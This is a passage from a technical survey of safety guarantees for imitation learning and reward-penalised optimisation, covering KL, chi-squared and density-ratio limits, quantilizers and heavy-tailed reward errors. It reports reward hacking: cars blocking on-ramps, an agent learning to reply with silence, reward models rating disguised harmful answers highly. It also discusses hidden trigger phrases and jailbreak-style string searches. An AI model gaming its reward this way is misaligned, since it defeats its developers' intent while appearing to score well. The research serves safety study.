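Transformers use the same weights at every position, so the first and third rows apply to language models. Foster and colleagues prove that the bound in the third row is unavoidable in the worst case, even with only two policies to choose between. The bound improves to linear growth in H if no single action can change the later reward much.

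Realizability, the assumption that the class contains the demonstrator, matters more. Approximation theorems do not establish it, because they guarantee only that some policy in the class is close to the demonstrator. If the best policy in the class has an average error rate of ε per step, behaviour cloning that minimizes the number of mistakes can lose RHε however much data it has, so the loss again grows with the horizon. Foster and colleagues give a bound without the horizon factor for log loss, but it measures misspecification by the chi-squared divergence between whole trajectories. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a chi-squared divergence of 0.001, the divergence for the whole trajectory is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7, so the bound may still depend on the horizon through the misspecification term.

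In their experiments, each demonstrator was a neural network and its imitator had the same architecture, so realizability held by design. They scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator's total reward was the same at every horizon. For Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, the imitator's loss hardly changed as the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps. The loss fell slightly for the Atari game Beamrider, rose a little in a simple driving game, and rose clearly in a task that required a small transformer to close brackets in the right order.

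Foster and colleagues attribute the last two results to the more complex policy needed at longer horizons. Consistent with this, the demonstrators' weights grew with H, more for brackets than for driving, though the size of the weights is only a rough guide to how much data a class needs.

### Continuous actions

The Hellinger guarantee is uninformative when a robot imitates a demonstrator whose actions are exact real numbers. If the demonstrator turns a wheel by 0.3 radians and the imitator by 0.300000001, the two deterministic policies never take the same action, so their total variation and Hellinger distances are both 1, the maximum. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this precise for functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope at most 1. A learner can reach an L2 error of about 1/n from n exact samples,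 but in the worst case its expected rate of inexact answers is still 100 per cent.

An L2 bound on the actions is still available, but it may say very little about what happens when the imitator takes control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the L2 error on demonstrations is of order ε while the error in execution is at least of order

1.05^H × ε,

until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how sharply the imitator's actions can vary. The factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. Ignoring constants, an L2 error of one in a million becomes an error of about 0.02 after 200 steps.

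In these problems, the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially both under its control and when nobody acts. A learner can still make deviations grow, because it doesn't know how the system responds. Suppose a deviation x becomes 0.5x + bu after a correction u, where b is 1 or −1 and the learner doesn't know which. At each step, the correction u = −0.6x shrinks the deviation to a tenth of its size if b = 1, but increases it by 10 per cent if b = −1.

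The proof builds on two-dimensional systems of this kind. Each demonstrator stabilises its own system and destabilises the other, and the demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe but not match the demonstrations. The result therefore covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, even if it is given the reward, as long as it returns a smooth policy that depends only on the current state and adds at most a fixed kind of noise.

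More complicated policies can avoid this problem. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard system, ordinary cloning with squared loss accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking) helped further. Even so, taking random actions or no action at all led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations also prevent the problem, because the learner then sees how the demonstrator corrects deviations. If the system is unstable when left alone, demonstrations without that spread may not be enough for any method.

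Walker2d has continuous actions too, and its demonstrator always played one exact action in each state. The imitator drew its actions from a bell curve, so it had no chance of repeating them exactly. The flat loss in that experiment therefore doesn't follow from the Hellinger theorem, but it shows that exponential growth is not universal. If actions were rounded to a grid, the theorem would apply to the rounded policy, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can themselves compound exponentially.

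### The coverage profile

For text, where exact matches are possible, the KL divergence has a different weakness. It can grow with response length even when the model is good enough for its purpose. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) studies models that produce many responses to a prompt and keep the one a grader scores highest. Such a model only needs to give good responses enough probability to turn up among N attempts, even if its probabilities don't match the demonstrator's. The coverage profile at N, Cov_N, measures how often the model falls short of this. It is the probability, under P and the demonstrator, that p/q is at least N, so smaller values are better.

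To bound it by the KL divergence, write r for the ratio p/q. The average of 1/r under the demonstrator is at most 1, so KL is at least the average of ln r − 1 + 1/r. This expression is never negative, and it increases once r exceeds 1. Responses with r ≥ N therefore contribute at least (ln N − 1) × Cov_N, which gives, for N > e,

Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e).

With a KL divergence of 0.1 and N = 1,000, at most 1.7 per cent of the demonstrator's responses are this badly covered. Some pairs of distributions almost reach this bound, so no bound based on KL alone can be much tighter.

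The KL bound on the coverage profile is often far too loose for long responses. Suppose a model matches the demonstrator on 99 per cent of prompts, and on the rest the log ratio is exactly H for every response of H tokens, so the divergence is 1 per token. The overall KL divergence is then 0.01 × H, which is 1 at 100 tokens and 10 at 1,000. The coverage profile at N = 1,000 is 1 per cent at both lengths, because it counts each poorly covered response once, however large the log ratio. At 1,000 tokens, the KL bound on the profile is 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

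Chen and colleagues prove that learning can behave in the same way. For one simple class of next-token models, the KL divergence after n demonstrations is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4, whichever member of the class the learner picks. With H = 10,000 tokens and n = 1,000 demonstrations, this bound is 2.5. But if the class has few parameters, the coverage profile of the maximum-likelihood model depends on H only through its logarithm. This is because a model with poor coverage loses at least about ln N in log likelihood on each response it misses, so it can't have the highest likelihood overall. The result holds for the exact maximiser, but in some cases plain stochastic gradient descent brings back a dependence on H. They show that rescaling the gradients removes it.

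They tested the effect on small transformers that had to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Only one path was valid in 94 per cent of the graphs. Another 5 per cent required a choice between two nodes in half of the layers, following a parity rule too difficult for the model to learn. In the remaining 1 per cent, the demonstrator chose at random among 16 paths. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the number of layers, but the coverage profile did not. Both results would be expected from the design, because guessing at every choice in the difficult group adds about 0.14 to the KL divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24, while that group can never add more than 5 percentage points to the coverage profile.

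A second experiment showed that coverage can worsen while the KL divergence falls. In this experiment, 90 per cent of the graphs followed one rule and 10 per cent the opposite rule, and the model could not tell the two kinds apart. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then worsened, as the model improved on the common kind by doing worse on the rare one. A developer who selected the version with the lowest average loss would have chosen one that largely failed to cover the rare graphs.

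### Harmful responses and the opposite ratio

Good coverage limits how many of the demonstrator's responses the model misses, but not what else the model produces. Suppose a model copies the demonstrator half the time and otherwise gives a harmful response that the demonstrator would never give. Half of the model's responses are harmful, but p/q is 2 for every response the demonstrator gives, so the coverage profile takes its best possible value, zero, for every N above 2.

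A grader that detects harm could discard those responses, so the model may still be a good starting point for further training. Without a reliable grader, safety depends on the opposite ratio, q/p, which is infinite for the harmful response. If q/p never exceeded C, no response could be more than C times as likely under the model as under the demonstrator. Penalties that keep a policy close to a trusted one during reinforcement learning limit the average logarithm of this ratio.

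The KL divergence from demonstrator to model does reflect the harm in this example. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the bound 1 − e^(−KL) is exactly 50 per cent.

### Unusual prompts

All these distances are averages over prompts. If the KL divergence averages 0.001, the imitator does things that the demonstrator never does in at most 0.1 per cent of responses, but those failures can be concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose that on certain prompts the imitator does such things 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise copies the demonstrator. Each of these prompts has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9, so an average of 0.001 allows about one in every 7,000 prompts to be like this. If a hidden trigger phrase caused this behaviour and appeared in one prompt in a million, it would add only 0.000007 to the average.

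The density-ratio bound from the previous section carries over because the divergence at each prompt is never negative. If no prompt becomes more than 100 times as likely, a divergence of 0.001 becomes at most 0.1, and the upper limit on the probability of forbidden acts rises to about 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues also assume that prompts keep the same distribution after training, and say that relaxing this assumption would introduce a coefficient for the distribution shift. Even a KL divergence of zero does not constrain what the imitator does on prompts outside the support of P.

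The same is true of the Hellinger theorem. It removes the penalty for long responses to familiar prompts, but a response to an unfamiliar prompt can go wrong at the first token.

### Longer sequences

A guarantee for responses of H tokens also covers their prefixes, because every term in the chain rule is non-negative. Like the transformer approximation theorem of Yun and colleagues, the guarantee does not cover token H + 1.

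*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) studies whether transformers of a fixed size can tell if a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s (its parity) as the string gets longer. In the simpler case, each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position. Fixing a small fraction of the bits can then control where the heads attend, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the other bits. Parity depends on every bit, so such a transformer must fail on long enough strings.

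Real transformers spread their attention over all positions. Hahn proved that in such models, changing one bit in a string of length n moves the final activation by at most a constant divided by n, provided the network's other operations are smooth. But changing one bit always reverses the string's parity. As strings get longer, the model must therefore give nearly the same probabilities to strings with opposite parity, and its log loss approaches that of guessing.

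A model can have perfect accuracy even when its KL divergence from the correct answers is close to that of a coin toss. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that recognises parity at every length. When the input length n, including a start marker, is even, the model's final score has a magnitude of at most 2/n². At n = 1,000, the correct answer therefore gets a probability of at most 0.5000005. A program that always takes the likelier answer is right every time, but one that samples from the model's probabilities is wrong almost half the time.

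Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, can bring the log loss close to zero at every length, but only if it omits the small constant that every implementation known to Chiang and Cholak adds for numerical stability. They could not get a transformer to learn parity by ordinary training, although they tried many settings. When they varied a single weight of their hand-built solution, the loss oscillated so fast that gradient descent would have little chance of finding the right value. These limits apply to a single pass over the string. Chiang and Cholak cite proofs that transformers allowed to generate unlimited intermediate steps can carry out any computation.

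Ordinary training does produce a failure on an easier task, in which the model must report whether the first bit of a string is 1. Transformers trained on strings of about 10 bits did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000. Chiang and Cholak explain this with a simplified model in which the first position gets an attention score of c and the other n − 1 positions get 0. The first position's weight is e^c, against a total of n − 1 for the others, so it outweighs them only if c is greater than ln(n − 1). A score of 2.2 is enough for n = 10, but n = 1,000 requires about 6.9. Training on short strings doesn't require the model to learn the larger score, so its loss can be close to zero at the training length and close to that of guessing at the longer one.

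Multiplying all attention scores by ln n fixes this fault. With that change, the transformers reached perfect accuracy on strings of 1,000 bits from every training length that Chiang and Cholak tried. They also tested the change on English-to-Vietnamese translation. When they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, it raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same distribution of lengths.

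## Optimising a policy while keeping it close to a trusted one

Developers often train a policy further after it has learned to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to those choices and then train the policy to score highly on it. This shifts the distribution of responses, in a direction that depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, all equally common in the training data. The best has a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except a worthless one, which it scores 2. A random response has a one-in-a-million chance of being the worthless one, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always produces it.

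In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained self-driving cars in a traffic simulator to raise the average speed of all vehicles. When cars drive as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, based on total commute time, fell from about −2,300 under human-like driving to −57,400.

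The usual remedy is to keep the new policy close to a base policy the developer trusts, such as the imitator that RLHF starts from. The protection this gives depends on the measure of closeness.

### Accurate rewards and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, the shortfall from the best possible return divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They call a data distribution P over states and actions safe for an error ε and a regret L if, whenever a reward model's mean absolute error under P is at most ε times the true reward's range, any policy that is optimal for that model has regret below L.

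If P gives every state–action pair some probability, a small enough ε makes it safe. It is sufficient that

ε < ρ × p_min × L/√2,

where p_min is the probability of the rarest pair. The factor ρ is the range of possible returns divided by the largest range that rewards of this size could produce, so it is at most 1. With a million equally common pairs and L = 0.1, ε must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. No proof could relax this condition by more than a factor of √2. For prompts and responses, p_min is so small that no developer could verify the required accuracy.

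For a fixed ε, P is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the state–action pairs it visits have total probability less than ε under P. A reward model could give the maximum reward to each of those pairs and be correct everywhere else. Its error would be at most the full range on a set of probability below ε, so its mean error would be below ε. The bad policy would collect the maximum reward at every step, so it would be optimal for the learned reward.

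In a summary of the paper on LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, including one in which a cat emoji replaces every space. That style rarely appears in the training data, so a reward model can rate it highly with almost no increase in its average error. Adding examples of the style would fix this case but not the general problem. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two visit the same state–action pair, any data distribution P must give the pairs visited by at least one of them a total probability of ε or less, which makes P unsafe. For ε = 0.001, a thousand harmful styles are enough.

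Regularisation, which here means a penalty for moving away from the base policy, changes the size of the false reward needed. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives a response y a probability proportional to

(base probability of y) × e^(learned reward of y/β).

Suppose β = 0.1 and a harmful response has a base probability of 10⁻⁹ and a true reward of 0, while all other responses earn 1. Without the penalty, a learned reward just above 1 would make the policy choose the harmful response. With the penalty, the learned reward must be about 3.1 for the policy to choose it half the time, because 0.1 × ln(10⁹) is about 2.1. This error adds about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to the average error under the base policy. A response a thousand times rarer would need another 0.7 of learned reward, but its weight in the average would be a thousand times smaller.

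Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF. If every prompt has at least one bad response with a low enough probability under the base policy, then training the reward model on the base policy's responses is unsafe, whatever the distribution of prompts. They also prove that, for any penalty strength, a sufficiently accurate reward model leads to a policy with lower regret than the base policy, unless the base policy is already optimal for the penalised true reward.

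These are worst-case results, so a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model has a low average error on it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues also give an exact test for safety without regularisation, a set of linear inequalities on P, but computing these inequalities requires the true reward.

### One rare event under three limits

Consider an event that the base policy produces with probability b = 10⁻⁹, and let a be its probability under the optimised policy.

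A total variation budget of δ allows a to rise to b + δ. With δ = 0.01, that is about 1 per cent, ten million times the original probability.

A KL penalty in RLHF averages ln(policy/base) under the optimised policy, the reverse of the order used for imitation in the previous section. The cheapest way to raise the event's probability is to rescale everything inside the event by one factor and everything outside it by another, which gives a divergence of

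a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

At a = 0.059, the first term is 0.059 × ln(5.9 × 10⁷), or about 1.06, and the second is about −0.06. A budget of 1 nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) therefore allows the event to happen about 6 per cent of the time.

A density-ratio cap of 100 limits a to 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷.

| Probability under the base policy | Total variation at most 0.01 | KL at most 1 nat | Density ratio at most 100 |
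|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.1% | 22% | 10% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 5.9% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 1% | 2.7% | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Under the KL budget, making the event a billion times rarer in the base policy only about halves the highest probability the optimised policy can give it. A tighter budget lowers this limit, but 0.01 nats still allows an event with base probability 10⁻⁹ to reach about 0.08 per cent. With 20 nats, the same event can happen 97 per cent of the time.

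### Quantilizers

A q-quantilizer applies the density-ratio cap directly. It ranks the base policy's actions by the learned or specified reward, keeps the highest-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to q, and samples from them in proportion to those probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so q = 0.01 gives the cap of 100.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proof that the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. This is the change-of-measure bound from the section on density ratios, with the cost in place of the squared error. It holds for any non-negative cost, including costs the designer never thought of. If the base policy causes a million dollars of damage once in a billion actions, its expected cost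 is a tenth of a cent per action, and the quantilizer's is at most ten cents.

Drawing 100 responses from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest reward has the same cap, because the chance that a given response is among the 100 is at most 100 times its base probability. This procedure's KL divergence from the base policy is about 3.6 nats if no two responses have the same reward. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of the 10⁻⁹ event to 20 per cent, so a measured KL divergence doesn't show how well a policy avoids rare events.

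The cap multiplies over repeated decisions. An agent that chooses from the top 1 per cent of actions at each of ten steps can make a sequence of actions 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing from the top 1 per cent of whole ten-step plans keeps the cap at 100, but the agent must then evaluate complete plans. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that the method depends heavily on the choice of base distribution.

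Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed when the guarantee is useful. The paper defines true performance as the specified reward plus an unspecified part *I*, and treats the demonstrations as adequate if *I* averages at least −k over them. If *I* is never positive, a q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its average specified reward minus k/q, and no other strategy gives a better guarantee. If *I* has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, because a few demonstrations with very large unspecified benefits can offset very large harms in the average, and the quantilizer may keep the harmful demonstrations and discard the beneficial ones. Plain imitation then has the best guarantee.

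Carey tested quantilizers on a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed reward. Quantilizers beat full optimisation on all three. Compared with imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better on the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and pinball. The guarantee applied only to pinball, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the theorem. Carey's quantilizers were also networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximate the distribution that has the cap.

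### Chi-squared penalties on the states visited

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting the chi-squared divergence, which is a stricter constraint than limiting the KL divergence but a looser one than capping the density ratio. With a chi-squared limit of 1, an event that has probability 10⁻⁹ under the trusted policy can have probability up to about √(10⁻⁹), or 3 × 10⁻⁵, under the optimised policy.

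They assume that the learned reward has correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove

true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

The learned reward is r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift in policy can change the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and the rest of the learned gain must come from the true reward. For r = 0.9 and a learned gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 if χ² = 1. At χ² = 10 the bound is −0.42, so the policy may be worse than before. The bound does not require sup-norm accuracy, but the developer has to know r, and r must hold over the base policy's whole distribution.

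The divergence in this theorem compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, whereas RLHF penalises only differences in the choice of action. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy trained on a reward that included the price of insulin gave only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action choices can give a lower bound on the true gain in general.

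| Penalty | True reward, glucose control (thousands) | True reward, RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| None | −599 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on visited states and actions | −48.9 | equivalent to actions |
| Chi-squared on visited states and actions | −47.6 | equivalent to actions |
| Base policy, no optimisation | −72.6 | 16.37 |

In the glucose task, penalising visited states and actions made far more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. In RLHF, chi-squared's advantage over KL is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The table shows each penalty at its best strength, but a developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to estimate that strength.

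### Closeness to an imitator

The base policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, so the developer wants the optimised policy to stay close to how those people behave. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that the KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Even if the imitator is close to the people and the optimised policy is close to the imitator, the divergence from the optimised policy to the people can be infinite.

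Limiting how far a policy can move from an imitator cannot correct errors that the imitator already makes. Suppose the demonstrator never deletes a user's files and the imitator does so with probability 0.001. The divergence from demonstrator to imitator is only 0.001 nats, but an optimised policy within 1 nat of the imitator can delete files 22 per cent of the time, as the first row of the earlier table shows. A density-ratio cap of 100 would still allow deletions 10 per cent of the time.

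A careful imitator may have to make such errors in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits. For any event that has never happened before, each model has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then acts to obtain nearly the maximum reward. The counterpart's program is longer by Δ bits, which are used to describe the event and the reward and to encode one further number and a search procedure. Both models fit all past data equally well, so training on those data cannot separate them. The counterparts therefore keep at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

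When the event happens, a policy can switch to reward-seeking behaviour while adding at most Δ bits of KL divergence in total, or 0.69Δ nats. For Δ = 100, this is 69 nats over the rest of the agent's life. Averaged over a million tokens, it is 0.00007 nats per token, which would look negligible on a training chart. Simple unprecedented events become scarcer with more data, but the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

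A density-ratio cap would be much stricter here. If the switch has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the imitator, a cap of 100 over the agent's whole life keeps the agent's probability of switching to at most about 10⁻²⁸. The cap is no longer much stricter if the switch is fairly likely under the imitator.

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so Cohen and colleagues tested a related effect in the open-weight language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in conversation with a student, which Mixtral also played, and earned a reward for each student reply. A separate model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and an empty reply scored 0.5. The agent's architecture kept its KL divergence from Mixtral within a fixed budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

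With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. After a few silent turns, Mixtral predicted more silence from both speakers, so most of the agent's KL divergence arose at the start, and it then received a reward of 0.5 per turn. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the unoptimised teacher over the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85 per cent. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

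Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) of the human conversations that Mixtral was trained on includes a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent is further from the humans than from the imitator. The experiment supports the claim that optimisation can exploit an imitator's tendency to continue a simple pattern. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

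Despite these results, Cohen and colleagues rank KL above total variation. An event that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from it, as the last row of the earlier table shows. They prove that, under a total variation limit, the optimal policy increases the probability only of actions that maximise the expected reward. This happens even when the base policy copies the demonstrator perfectly, and it is the behaviour the limit is meant to prevent when the reward is wrong.

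### An imitator that asks for help

One proposed remedy is to replace the base policy with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator uses 0.5 and 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to act.

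As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least its divergence from the demonstrator, so keeping the first within 1 nat also keeps the second within 1 nat. The optimised policy can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. However, KL still limits rare events only weakly. If the demonstrator would do something with probability 10⁻⁹, a budget of 1 nat allows the optimised policy to do it up to about 6 per cent of the time.

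The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The price of a small α is more requests for help. If θ_t is the chance of a request at step t and there are |A| actions, the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12)/α³.

If the sum of cubes is finite, requests become rarer but need not stop. For example, θ_t = 1/√t has a finite sum of cubes and leads to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

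In a toy example, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. There were 531,441 possible demonstrators, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. If all models start with equal weight, the theoretical bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for estimating the number of requests in this example.

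Another theorem in the paper bounds the probability of any event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator always acted. With the toy example's constants, the bound is useful over 1,000 steps only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁸). In practice, the guarantee covers only events the demonstrator would never cause.

The method also assumes that one of the models is exactly right, and nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for large networks. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a first step, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes could happen, since all its members could miss the same possibility. If the models disagree about everything, the policy can do nothing without help.

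*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to k existing models. The user assumes that some s of them are safe. In each round, the algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the response with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. With k = 5 and s = 3, it never accepts a response that only two models could produce. After R rejections, it abstains.

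Multiplying the chance of drawing a response by the chance of accepting it gives the average of the s lowest probabilities. In each round, the risk of a harmful output is therefore at most the average risk of the s safest models, and over R rounds it is at most R times that. If the average is 10⁻⁹ and R is 10, the bound is 10⁻⁸. This bound has the form of a density-ratio cap and doesn't require anyone to recognise harm, but it fails if the supposedly safe models share a fault. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), excludes models that seem unsafe for a particular task from the group.

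### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the base policy is the one the developer trusts. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the learned reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. A tail is heavy if the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0.

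In the proof, the base policy is modified so that rewards above t have probability c/t, which contributes at least c to the average reward. Suppose the base policy earns more than t with probability t⁻³, and let c = 10. The KL divergence from the base policy is then close to (c/t) × ln((c/t)/t⁻³) = (10/t) × ln(10t²).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Contribution to average reward | KL divergence |
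|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻³ | at least 10 | 0.02 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | at least 10 | 0.0003 |

In the first row, 99.9 per cent of responses are ordinary and the rest exploit errors in the reward, so the user gains nothing. If the reward instead followed a normal distribution, a divergence of 0.02 could raise the average reward by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty makes the true utility grow without limit if the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper bound. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the true utility follows a standard normal distribution and the learned reward is exact, except for responses with utility between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. Selecting for higher and higher learned reward then favours mediocre responses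 with large errors, and the average true utility tends to zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave approximately normal scores on text written by a language model, but its results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for jailbreaks. Using the best string in 1 per cent of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the trusted policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so these models did not show the failure in the theorem. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and later reward models may differ.

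A bounded reward prevents this failure. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β has a density ratio of at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 but about 10⁴³ for β = 0.01. Bounding the reward can cause other problems. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

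*Catastrophic Goodhart* left open whether another penalty could deal with heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a limit on the Rényi divergence can. This family includes ln(1 + χ²) and gives large density ratios more weight than KL does. For rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to constants, the theorem bounds the average reward at any fixed limit on the divergence. With the chi-squared divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same conclusion for any reward with finite variance. In the first row of the table above, χ² is about (10⁻³)²/10⁻¹² = 10⁶, so a modest limit would exclude that policy. However, bounding the learned reward does not ensure that the gains within the bound are real.

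Tails also matter when rewards are bounded. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies methods that reweight a model's responses by their scores at inference time, without changing the model. With scores between 0 and 1, the relevant tail is the share of the base policy's responses that score close to 1. The paper argues that shifting probability towards responses with rare, extreme scores can amplify the reward model's errors.

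Other work lowers the reward where it is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic reward that, for normally distributed uncertainty with mean μ and standard deviation σ, equals

μ − σ²/(2β).

With β = 0.1, a response with an estimated reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 counts as 0.55, while one with an estimate of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as 0.75, so the policy prefers the second. A weaker KL penalty automatically makes the reward more pessimistic. This pessimism would help with the cat-emoji answers only if the reward model's uncertainty rose on them. An ensemble whose members all make the same mistake has a small standard deviation, so the policy can still exploit that mistake.

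## Adversarial inputs and proofs about a particular network

An attacker often starts from an ordinary input and changes it slightly. Adversarial risk measures how much damage such changes can do. For a radius r and an input set K, it is

E [ max of |f(x′) − g(x′)|² over all x′ in K within r of x ], with x drawn from P.

At r = 0, adversarial risk is the mean squared error. It never falls as r grows, and once every ball of radius r covers K, it equals the square of the sup error over K. Adversarial risk therefore lies between the mean squared error and the squared sup error, and r determines how close it is to each.

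Unlike the L2 error, it depends on where the errors are. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and two networks are each wrong by 1 on a millionth of the interval. The first network's errors are all in one block, while the second's are in 1,023 evenly spaced strips, as can happen with the narrow networks of Park and colleagues.

| Radius r | Adversarial risk, one block | Adversarial risk, 1,023 strips |
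|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003% | 0.2% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02% | 20% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.2% | 100% |

Researchers define a successful attack on a classifier in different ways, two of which appear in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026). One definition requires the classifier to be wrong at the altered input. The other requires only that its answer changes, assuming that such a small alteration doesn't change the true label.

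### Why rare errors can be close to most inputs

In high dimensions, even a very small error region can lie near most inputs. Suppose the inputs have d independent coordinates, each following a standard normal distribution, and the network is wrong on a region E of probability μ. By a classical inequality, the probability that an input lies within r of E is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The bound is exact when E is a half-space. Any other region of the same probability is at least as close to most inputs.

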